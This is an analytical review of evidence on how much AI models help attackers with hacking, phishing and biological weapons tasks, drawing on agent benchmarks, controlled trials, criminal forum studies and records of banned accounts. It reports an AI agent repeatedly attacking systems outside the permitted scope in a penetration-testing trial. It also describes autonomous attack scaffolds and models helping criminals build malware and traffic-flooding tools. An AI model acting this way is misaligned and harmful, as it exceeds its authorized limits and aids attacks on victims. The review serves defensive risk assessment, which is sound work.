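Tang and colleagues ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges, each with three of the models that contestants could use. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge. This is how many of the 17 they solved:

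| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's private security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| New York University's contest agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench's contest agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95 in model use. Tang and colleagues conclude that people's prompts often limited the teams more than the models' reasoning did. This is plausible, but some of the agents' advantage came from better software, because the contestants' assistant was deliberately not an automatic solver.

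Sonnet 4.5 solved between 3 and 12 challenges, depending on the scaffold. Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, solved only 3 even with the best scaffold. Yet Haiku 3.5 did well with Incalmo, probably because Incalmo's builders had already written code for the kinds of flaw in their test networks, while the contest's challenges were new. Software written by experts can help a weak model with problems the experts foresaw, but a new problem requires a model that can work out the answer itself.

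The two agents designed for such contests also lost to Claude Code, a general coding assistant. They restricted the model to a fixed set of special tools, while Claude Code could install whatever it needed. A novice choosing between them might reasonably have picked a specialised one and done worse.

Expert help still improved the best agent's results. Its developers returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional help. It then solved two of them, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it in first place. On one challenge, the agent had wasted its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, and someone experienced in reverse engineering told it to read the code instead. The developers already knew which challenges needed help, so the new score is not a fair contest result, but it shows that a few well-chosen hints helped even a strong agent.

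### Tasks chosen for novices

The contest was harder than most of what an unskilled attacker would attempt. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues instead chose eight tasks that a novice with few resources might realistically try, and had experts confirm that each step was feasible. Most of the ten mid-2025 models they tested produced functionally complete code.

In the part of the study with people, 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with code from a model and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would get further than one without it. That estimate was not statistically significant, probably because there were only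 eight tasks.

Among people who worked in both conditions, the weaker performers gained most. Those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their gap with the top performers. Some of this gain may be chance, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time. A novice who gets one step further may also still not complete an attack. The study is better evidence that model-written code helps beginners than that prompting can replace an expert.

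RAND found a much bigger change when it replaced the chatbot with an agent. In its earlier experiment, people using chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges, even with up to eight hours. In 2026, Claude Code running newer models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers needed only simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck.

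Both the model and the scaffold changed between the two experiments, so RAND's results cannot show which mattered more. In one case, a model also saved time by building on progress a different model had left on the target. But someone attacking a similar system gets the new model and scaffold together, and doesn't need to know which mattered more.

### Expertise that others can download

Prompting has been found to take skill, but the strongest counterargument is that only one person needs that skill. An expert can write the instructions, build the scaffold and publish both for everyone else to download. Singer and colleagues released all of Incalmo's code for defenders and researchers to use. Later users don't have to know how to write the task programs or keep track of a network.

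Schneier on Security expects people to pass AI models around the way they passed hacking tools to script kiddies. The essay also argues that small models, especially when several work together, are already as good as the leading ones. In the AI Security Institute's tests, however, open-weight models were months behind. Even so, an attacker may not need the best model if the toolkit handles the difficult steps, as Incalmo did for Haiku 3.5.

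Older attack tools stopped working when they encountered something their developers had not expected, but a model can sometimes find a way around the problem. Anthropic describes a simulated attack from 2025 in which researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of ready-made tools, one of which was unreliable. When that tool failed, Claude used a different known technique for the same purpose. The laboratory estimated that the system cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours.

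Attackers already divide the work this way. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an intruder who often gave only vague instructions and let the agent fill in the gaps. In operations covered by Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), multi-agent frameworks did much of the work while humans chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

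Skill in choosing what to attack is harder to replace with prompts and software. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, models solved nine of ten challenges that had a clear target and a definite sign of success. The researchers also compared an agent with a human analyst on a real case. According to SC Media, the agent worked for an hour and took about 500 actions without finding the weakness, which was an exposed administration page that still had its default password. The analyst searched more widely and found it in about five minutes. This was a single case, and newer models may search better, but a novice relying on that agent would not have known that it was looking in the wrong place.

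A shared toolkit is also easier to block. Incalmo's task programs issue nearly the same commands for every user, so a defender who learns to recognise them can block many attackers. The model's choices vary more, but they affect only which task comes next. An agent that writes its own commands, as Sonnet 4.5 did on the Equifax network, gives defenders less of a fixed pattern to look for, but this approach needs a stronger model.

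## Controlled experiments with people

Researchers can measure how much a model helps people by giving similar people the same task and letting only some of them use the model. If the researchers choose who gets the model at random, the groups should otherwise be alike, and a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. In another design, each person attempts one task with the model and a different task without it. This requires fewer people, but practice on one task may help with the next.

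Participants without the model can still use other resources, such as a search engine or free hacking tools. None of the main trials so far gave one group extra computing power instead of a model, so none directly compares a model with a cloud account. A 2024 phishing trial comes closest to making that comparison.

### Early hacking trials

In June 2023 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had four people play online hacking games for a week. Three had never written code, and the fourth had three years' experience. They used either ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, or Google Search and other websites. DFRLab published an account in 2024 without a figure for how much ChatGPT helped, and four people were too few for such a figure to mean much.

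The participants' comments are more useful. Participants said they got basic commands from ChatGPT much faster than from a web search. But one spent more than an hour on the wrong approach because of an incorrect value ChatGPT had supplied, and called its ease of use a "false comfort". On one task, ChatGPT had to reverse a 30-character string. It put 25 characters in the right place, including those at the start and end, so a novice could easily miss the mistake.

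A year later, Meta tested its own model, Llama 3 405B, with more people. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which involved 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine using search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different machine of similar difficulty with Llama as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from exploring the network to gaining higher privileges.

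With Llama, the novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Results varied so much from person to person that chance could explain all of these differences. No novice finished a whole attack with or without Llama.

Everyone worked without Llama first, so practice may have made Llama look more helpful than it was. Other problems made it look less helpful. Some of the second sessions, when participants had Llama, ran into their meetings, and some participants didn't like to interrupt its long answers. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they could have detected only a large effect. The trial fits the view that chatbots of 2024 offered little help beyond that of a search engine, but a moderate benefit for novices could have gone unnoticed.

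### Forty penetration testers

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial with 40 people who had done this work. The researchers sorted them into 20 pairs with similar experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use a model.

All 40 participants had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same practice network, using a computer with the usual free hacking tools. Half could also use Claude Code, running the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model, while the other half could not use any language model. Participants had to decide for themselves what to attack and when they had proved a weakness, because there was no hidden string to find. Experts checked each reported finding against the evidence and scored it from 1 point, for minor information, to 8, for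 complete control of a machine. Yu and colleagues also ran the model once without a person.

| | People with the model | People without it | Model alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of accepted findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted range | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

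The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the model made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand trials. The share of people who got into the internal network rose from 15% to 65%, an efficacy uplift of about 4.3. With only 20 people in each group, the true gain could plausibly be from about 20 to 70 percentage points. The model cost about $7.50 a person, or 5% of each participant's fee of roughly $150.

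This is the strongest evidence from any trial that a model helps people attack networks, and the group without the model already had free hacking tools. But the highest individual score, 158, came from someone in that group, while the best score with the model was 135. The group without the model also found 16 weaknesses that nobody using it found, 11 of them serious.

The trial does not show whether skilled or less skilled people gained more. Yu and colleagues used four levels of experience to form the pairs, but did not report a separate effect for each level. Only one pair was at the lowest level and three were at the highest, so a breakdown would not have been very informative. Even the least experienced pair had worked on practical projects. The trial by Che and colleagues, in which model-written code got novices almost a step further, is better evidence about true beginners. *Can AI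 Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared the result of one novice using an agentic offensive framework with those of 29 earlier contestants, but one person's result cannot separate the effect of the software from that of talent or practice.

The people without the model may also have been at an unusual disadvantage. In a separate survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used language models for it in the past year. If the participants had similar habits, the half without the model had to give up part of their normal way of working, so the gap may overstate how much a model would help someone used to working without one.

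### What people did for the model

The 20 people who used the model gave it the whole task at the start, then intervened 1,131 times in total. Each person intervened between 8 and 182 times. In 48% of the interventions they gave the model a target, a method or a next step, and in 21% they restricted or stopped what it was doing. The model continued with the same line of attack after 65% of interventions, switched to a different one after 31%, and added a new one to the old one after the remaining 4%.

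Some of the switches were decisive. When an attack on one web application stalled, a participant noticed and sent the model to another, GoFinance, which led into the internal network. Working alone, the model kept attacking the first application and found 22 weaknesses, none of them on the internal network. Another participant kept going after the model reported that it had run out of options, and the model then found a way in. A third accepted a similar report and stopped.

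People who intervened more often tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.70). The interventions may not have caused the higher scores, because an attack that is going well gives a person more to direct. Still, extra computing alone was not enough for a high score. Two participants each used about 500 million tokens, but one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135.

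A supporter of the cloud argument could object that the model ran on its own only once. An attacker could start 20 copies on rented machines and would need only one to get in. The trial suggests that the copies might often fail in the same way, since 12 of the 13 people who got in with the model did so through GoFinance. Two people without the model got in through the network's gateway, but none of those 13 did. Nobody tested 20 unsupervised copies, though, so running many copies might still replace some of the human direction.

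The model was also harder to control. People using it tested forbidden systems 505 times, compared with 8 times in the other group. Four participants accounted for most of the 505. No systems are off limits to a criminal, but a criminal may not want a tool that draws attention by attacking extra ones.

### Generic, expert and model-written phishing

Rented machines are well suited to sending the same email to many people, so phishing trials bear more directly on the cloud comparison. In two 2023 studies reviewed by DFRLab, model-written emails fooled fewer people than emails by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested newer models in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Schneier, a co-author, has argued that AI widens access to attacks.

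They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who believed they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. Chance put each person in one of four groups of about 25:

| Email | How the team produced it | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Adapted from ordinary spam, with a mention of a research seminar | 12% |
| Expert-written | One email about research posts, sent to the whole group | 54% |
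| Model-written | A separate email for each person, based on a profile that a model had compiled from the web | 54% |
| Model-written, with human checks | The same, but a person could correct the profile or the wording | 56% |

The percentages are imprecise because each group had so few people. A standard 95% interval runs from about 4% to 30% for the generic email and from 35% to 72% for the fully automated ones. The ranges don't overlap, so the model's emails very probably did better than the generic one. The tie with the experts is less certain, because the true rates could differ by more than 20 points in either direction.

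The generic email is close to what an attacker can already send with a cloud account, and the model's emails got 4.5 times as many clicks as it did. But bulk mail can be more effective than the generic email. The experts' email was also bulk mail, in a sense, because everyone in the group received the same message, and it did as well as the emails the model tailored to each person. An attacker could have sent it to every student at a university from a rented machine.

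How much the model adds to bulk mailing therefore depends on what the attacker would otherwise have sent. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews a field experiment with 7,225 students in which the click rate for generic messages varied widely with the pretext. An average of 13.3% of students clicked across the eight conditions, but 37.3% clicked when the message was a threat about course registration, which required no personal research.

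Heiding and colleagues argue that their experts' email worked only because the recipients had so much in common, and that it would do worse with a larger and more varied audience. This is plausible, although they did not test it. With such an audience, the model's main advantage would be its price. Each model-written email cost about four cents, including the research. Doing the same work by hand took the team 34 minutes per recipient, which would cost about $4 even at the American federal minimum wage.

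Tailoring cost four cents an email and got 42 more clicks per hundred emails than the generic message, so each extra click cost about ten cents. That is a low price for a thief who can turn clicks into bank passwords. But four cents an email is more than a thousand times what the spam campaign in Herley's example could have afforded for a similar improvement.

The trial also leaves out parts of a real attack. Participants had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made it easier to find the right person online. The team counted a click as a success, but a thief still needs the victim to type a password. People with expertise had built the tool and written its prompt of more than 2,000 characters, so the result shows what a novice could do with a finished kit rather than an ordinary chatbot.

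Email filters also complicate the comparison, because they blocked the team's original spam and the team rewrote it until it got through. Real bulk mail often never arrives, so the 12% figure overstates its success. However, a good filter could stop the model's emails too. When the team prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for suspicious messages, it caught 97% of 363 phishing emails, most of them model-written, and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones.

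Later studies have extended this work more than repeated it. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report that model-written emails compromised 11% of 108 older volunteers. The rate in the earlier trial was 54%, but the recipients were different, and the 11% figure alone does not show how a human-written email would have done.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes a much larger field experiment, in which Czybik and colleagues used web searches to generate tailored emails, sent them to about 7,700 people and measured the clicks. An experiment with thousands of people in each group could detect a difference of two or three percentage points. *Engineered Persuasion* itself asked people what they would do with messages containing increasing amounts of workplace information, and their answers may differ from what they would do with a real email.

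### Why biology trials disagree

Two biology studies from 2026 show how much the measured uplift depends on the task. Both compared novices who had leading models from around mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. These ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This appears to be a ratio of odds, because accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a ratio of about 3.4. The gain is large, but the novices with models still got most answers wrong. On many of the tasks, the models did better alone than the novices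 did with them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether a person completed three linked tasks that represent part of the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These results show no sign of a benefit, but so few people succeeded that the 95% interval for the success rate with LLMs, relative to the rate without them, runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times.

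Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group, which makes the result more trustworthy. The researchers then combined the results of all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A modest benefit is therefore likely, though not certain.

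Much of the difference between the studies' results is probably due to the kind of work they tested. A novice can sometimes submit a model's answer unchanged for a computer task, but laboratory work also requires handling materials correctly for days. Both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models also frequently recommended the wrong materials for one task, and a novice had little chance of noticing.

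The uplift can also disappear when people without models have better information. On one of Zhang's tasks, the researchers gave all the novices the scientific paper that contained the key method. Those without models scored 0.58 and those with them 0.53, so the models gave no advantage. Problems with the instructions and some refusals by models make this result less reliable than the others. Rohlf raised a similar objection to the early hacking tests, where the attack code was often already public.

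Computer attacks are more like Zhang's tasks, because an agent can do the work directly by running commands. Recruiting money mules or persuading a company to pay a ransom may be more like laboratory work, where a person needs more than good instructions.

### How the designs differ

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) compares 11 studies of uplift with biological and other unconventional weapons. One was a classroom exercise with about three groups of students, all of which used a chatbot, so there was no control group. In a trial with 50 experts and 50 students, OpenAI found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, but had only 8 to 10 people in each group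 and gave no measure of uncertainty. In some studies researchers scored written plans, and in others they watched people work in laboratories, so the results cannot simply be averaged.

Gupta and colleagues ran the largest experiment at Amazon, with 527 non-experts. One group wrote a plan with a model, another wrote one without it, and a third wrote one without it and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The researchers had decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale.

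Only radiological weapons met this standard, and Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model. Yet specialists rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level for all four kinds of weapon. A model can therefore give expert-level answers without materially improving what people produce, perhaps because they could have found similar help elsewhere. Tests of a model working alone cannot show whether it improves what people produce.

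For at least one kind of weapon, the model had opposite effects on new plans and revised plans. A similar difference could matter for hacking, since a novice usually starts from nothing while an experienced attacker already has a method to improve.

| Trial | People | Baseline | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | 4, mostly beginners | Web search | GPT-3.5 | No effect size |
| Wan and colleagues | 62 novices and experts | Search engines | Llama 3 405B | No significant effect |
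| Yu and colleagues | 40 penetration testers | Free hacking tools | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65% got into the internal network, compared with 15% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 email recipients | Generic or expert-written email | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with profiles by GPT-4o | 54% clicked, compared with 12% (generic) or 54% (expert) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet | Several, including o3 and Claude Opus 4 | About 17% accuracy, compared with 5% |
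| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet | Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Search engine | An unreleased model | Material uplift for one of four kinds of weapon |

No hacking trial gave the people without a model a ready-made criminal service like those LabHost and LockBit sold. The strongest form of the cloud argument assumes that attackers can buy such services, so no one has yet tested it directly.

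### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would vary computing power and access to a model separately, which requires four groups:

| | One ordinary machine | Many rented machines |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Free tools and ready-made scripts | The same tools and scripts, running in parallel |
| Model | One agent | Many agents, running in parallel |

Let N be the success rate with neither extra computing nor a model, C the rate with extra computing only, M the rate with a model only, and B the rate with both. Computing adds C − N and the model adds M − N, so the model helps more if M is greater than C. For a fair comparison, the computing-only and model-only groups should have the same budget. Models and computing reinforce each other if B − N is greater than the sum of their separate gains.

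Suppose N is 10%, C is 15%, M is 40% and B is 60%. Extra computing would add 5 percentage points for an attacker without a model but 20 for one with a model. Asking which of the two helps more would miss much of the danger, because attackers can have both.

All four groups should have the best tools attackers can get without AI, including the kind of script Hutchins has in mind. Researchers would recruit novices, experienced testers and experts, and randomly assign people to groups within each skill level. They would use several unfamiliar networks, because results from a single network can depend on one weak entry point, as with GoFinance. Each network would have defenders who did not know which group was attacking. Before starting, the researchers would choose the main outcome, such as copying a valuable file before the defenders respond.

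A trial needs more people to detect a smaller effect. Fewer than 20 per group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in Yu's trial, 15% versus 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40%, each group would need about 350 people. With four groups at each of three skill levels, the trial would need 4,200 people, whose fees alone would be $630,000 at Yu's rate of about $150 each. A first trial could be designed to detect only large effects, with about 240 people and fees of $36,000.

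A phishing trial would be cheaper to run on a large scale. It would need a group that Heiding's trial lacked, in which everyone receives the same model-written email. Comparing that group with people who receive individually tailored emails would separate the effect of good writing from the effect of personal research. The researchers should leave ordinary email filters on and count how many people try to enter a password on a harmless page.

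Such a trial would have to report results per target and per dollar, because tailored emails could do better than generic ones on one measure and worse on the other. At four cents each, $100 pays for 2,500 tailored emails, which would bring in about 1,350 clicks at Heiding's rate. At the cost of Herley's spam campaign, the same $100 would pay for 12.5 million generic emails, which would match that total if one recipient in 9,000 clicked. As in the earlier example, the better choice depends on whether the attacker is short of money or targets.

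## How skilled attackers are, compared with GPT-4

Most of the people in these experiments were students, employees or professional testers. Criminals may be better or worse at the same tasks, which matters because a model helps most with tasks it can do better than the person using it. Someone who can't program can use it to produce code they couldn't have written, while an expert who could have written the same code in an hour only saves that hour.

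Nobody has given a sample of attackers the tests that GPT-4 took. Researchers have instead studied what attackers write to each other, what they leave on their computers and what they ask models to do.

### A few experts and many customers

In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues describe the criminal underground as a set of rings. A very small core turns software flaws into working attacks. A slightly larger group packages and sells the attacks, and a large group of script kiddies runs the packages. The outermost and largest groups aren't really technical, and they buy services, run scams, resell products or do graphic design.

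Collier and his colleagues interviewed people who ran booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, and found that they spent most of their time on dull administration. They configured servers, dealt with customers' problems and moved the site whenever a hosting company shut it down. Few competent people were willing to do this work, and some of those who did it quit out of boredom. A language model can do some of the same work.

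Sellers have also made cybercrime steadily easier for people without technical skill. Zeus, a program for stealing bank details, originally cost several thousand dollars, and buyers had to write or buy settings for the banks they wanted to attack. After its source code leaked, sellers began to set it up and maintain it for a monthly fee. Services like this let the skill barrier fall to "near zero", according to *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers. *The Professionalization of the Hacker Industry* (2022) compares malware with ordinary business software, which many people use without understanding how it works. Criminals can also recruit from outside the underground. *Entanglement* (2022) cites five Dutch criminal investigations in which offenders sought out people with IT expertise.

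Forum records fit this picture of specialists and customers. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymity network Tor. They divided fraud into six stages, from hacking tools to money laundering. Of 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted about only one stage. The 8.8% that posted about three or more wrote almost half of everything there. Only 89 accounts took part in all three later stages and at least one earlier stage.

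Posting is a poor measure of skill, since skilled thieves may not post much and some frequent posters may never steal anything. Many members also stayed only briefly. The typical account that posted about only one or two stages was active for less than a day. Still, few members seem to have known how to do every stage.

In 2023, GPT-4 could program better than people with no programming skills, a group that probably includes most people in the outer rings. To be useful to them, though, the model also has to be better than what they can buy.

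### What forum members say about models

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the Cambridge archive for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The team later extended the search to July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

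Most of the members who found models useful for programming could already program. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts from the internet before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Others warned that people who don't understand code can't tell which part has broken, or even ask the model to fix it. One member posted a method for disguising malware with a model's help, and another joked that criminals this unskilled would make a security analyst's job very easy.

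Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new flaw, meaningfully improve malware or make remote-control malware harder to detect. Beginners got little from coding assistants and relied on ready-made scripts. They also wanted to learn from other people, partly because they wanted to belong to the community. We would expect this if criminal services had already removed most of the need for skill.

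The chatbots that criminals sold to each other as special hacking models were no better. The apparent developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that ChatGPT could do as well or better. It ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open model, so someone who bought it in 2023 would have had something much weaker than GPT-4.

From January 2026, many forum members used Claude to write code, as ordinary programmers did. Beginners complained that they still couldn't produce anything useful. Other members said they had finished software with AI but complained that they couldn't make money from it, so writing the program had not been their main obstacle.

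Models made more difference to work that was already repetitive, such as filling websites with text to attract advertising or running fake social media accounts. One romance scammer described answering victims with a cloned voice and, in a few cases, a faked live video call. But others said lonely people now talked to chatbots instead, and the rest had grown more suspicious. A tool that helps each scammer can still leave scammers worse off as a group if they all use it on the same victims.

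*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed more than 160 forum conversations from a seven-month period. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that forum members in this study, too, said turning a model's code into working malware took expertise. Some members offered to set up models for others at an hourly rate, so attackers can also hire the AI skills they lack. Dupont expects AI to help fraudsters sooner and more profitably than malware writers.

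Sundriyal and colleagues found AI terms in only 0.30% of posts and comments on Dread. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the mentions. The community about attacking banks had three mentions in eight years, and the one about laundering money had five. The researchers conclude that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge. That seems too strong, because AI came up in only about 1% of posts and comments even in the hacking community. These figures may understate how much members use AI, though, because the list of terms did not include "AI" by itself and people can use a model without mentioning it. The data also end in January 2026, just as Hughes and colleagues saw use of Claude start to rise quickly.

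Open forums leave out invitation-only groups and people who work alone, and those who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real advance would create a market in tools and guides, and they saw little of one. That is a good argument about malware, which sellers can copy and resell, but a weaker one about a general-purpose model, because there may be nothing to resell. For example, when forum members asked for AI tools to automate web browsing, others told them to use mainstream companies' products.

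### Prompt logs that attackers left behind

Coding agents keep a record of their users' instructions, and some attackers forget to delete it. In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of logs and other files that attackers left behind. These logs show some attackers at work, unlike forum posts, which contain only what people choose to tell each other.

One operator with little understanding of programming used a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. The operator described what the program should do, gave very basic corrections and asked questions that made their lack of knowledge obvious. The program worked well enough for hijacked devices to connect to it, and the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model later objected to the work, which slowed repairs, but it had already supplied the basic program.

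A criminal could already buy such attacks cheaply from a booter. The operator therefore gained a service of their own, which they might have rented to others. Talos did not find that the operator had carried out or sold any attacks, and it is unclear how much the model helped to hijack the televisions.

Another operator was an experienced bulk mailer but a weak programmer. He had tens of millions of old email records. To find out which addresses still worked, he had a model build a system that sent each one a harmless-looking notice about a privacy policy. He understood how email companies judge senders and when they start blocking them, but his programming instructions to the model were sometimes as short as "u do it".

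The system ran, but its messages lacked a valid digital signature throughout the period the logs cover, and Gmail began to limit them. The operator knew enough about email to doubt a report that all 2,050 messages in a batch had arrived, but he couldn't program well enough to find the fault. He told the model to investigate, and it spent much of its time fixing problems it had caused. The case also qualifies the cloud argument about spam, because sending another million emails costs almost nothing only after somebody has built a system that can send them.

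A third operator, probably a French speaker, worked from public research on React2Shell, a flaw in popular website software. With a model's help, this person turned published attack code into a system that searched the internet for vulnerable websites and collected passwords and access keys from them. Talos rated the operator as average at running attacks and somewhat below average at programming. The operator's code mislabelled flaws and included features that didn't work.

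The operator started with a list of 90 million web addresses, according to the operator's notes. A shorter list contained 9,180 possible victims, and the recovered files held data from 54 targets. If all 54 came from the shorter list, about 0.6% of the attempts succeeded. That rate is enough when one rented server can scan millions of addresses. The server provided the capacity to work at this scale, and the model helped write the program that used it. Talos recovered no conversations between the operator and the model, so how much of the work the model did is uncertain.

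The most advanced case was Hephaestus, a scaffold that could run an attack without human help, from the first research on a victim to lasting control of its systems. It divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures. Over several months, its operators used it to break into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. As with Incalmo, the basic advantage was that experts did the hard thinking once and the agents could then reuse it.

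Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI adds. In the cases, skilled people achieved more with models, but they would probably have achieved more without them too, and Talos had no comparison group. The operator of the flooding software may have gained more than the builders of Hephaestus, relative to what each could have done alone. "Skill" also covers several abilities. The mailer and the React2Shell operator both knew their trade but lacked programming ability, and the model helped them most with programming.

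Finding a model on an attacker's computer is weak evidence that the attack depended on it. A Turkish-speaking operator had up to 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency, after getting into many of them with default or weak passwords. This was an old kind of crime that required little more than patience. The operator constantly used AI to manage servers, but the recovered conversations do not connect AI to the mining software.

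This evidence leaves out attackers who delete their logs or work from machines that researchers never find. They are probably more careful on average than those it includes, but not always more skilled, since even the builders of Hephaestus left traces. Talos also gives no total number of operators, so its cases show the range of attackers' skill but not how common each level is.

### Accounts that Anthropic banned

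A model provider can see its customers' requests even if they later erase traces of their activity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched the activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and recorded 13,873 uses of 482 techniques.

| What the account holder used Claude for | Share of accounts |
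|---|---|
| Developing malware or other attack tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Weakening a system's defences | 55% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help building and hiding tools. Relatively few used the model to move around inside a victim's network, a task Hutchins thinks a script could do. Over the year, use of the model to develop tools fell by 12%, while its use to look for accounts on a target system rose by 9%.

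Guru and colleagues argue that attackers no longer need to be among the most skilled to work across a whole attack. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques, a range they say might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years earlier. They also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation.

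This seems to contradict Talos because the two groups measured different things. Talos judged how well the results worked. Anthropic's score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm, so it indicates how worrying a case is, not whether the attack worked. A beginner who asks for dangerous software can score highly without ever using it successfully.

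The claim about whole attacks also needs a better baseline, because working across a whole attack had stopped being a reliable sign of technical skill before language models arrived. LockBit's partners did not have to write their own ransomware or build a payment site. Accounts that asked for help with 16 techniques did not necessarily carry them out. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move through a network, so most did not use it for every stage of an attack.

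According to Guru and colleagues, the most dangerous attackers now stand out for the scaffolds they build. The one account with the maximum score belonged to a spying campaign, whose operators had connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools so that Claude could choose and carry out the next step. Tests of Incalmo suggest that building such a scaffold takes skill, so skill still matters among the most dangerous attackers. But the number of techniques an attacker uses has become a poor sign of skill, since the spying campaign's account used 30, fewer than several low-risk accounts.

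The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favoured people who asked for a lot without hiding much.

Anthropic also cannot see attackers who use other companies' models or open-weight ones. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are catching up in hacking ability. If the most capable attackers leave Anthropic's models first, the remaining accounts will make attackers look less skilled than they are.

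### Skill by skill

GPT-4 was ahead of most attackers in some skills and behind the tools they could buy in others:

| Skill | Most forum members | GPT-4, 2023–24 | Best models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Reuse other people's scripts | Good at short, ordinary programs | Can complete security tasks that take an expert a full day |
| Writing | Use ready-made templates | Fluent, but less persuasive than experts | Probably at least as persuasive as experts |
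| Planning | Follow a guide or pay for a service | Lost its way in long tasks | Can take over a test network unaided |
| Finding new flaws | Almost nobody can | Rarely, except in simple websites | Have helped defenders find thousands |
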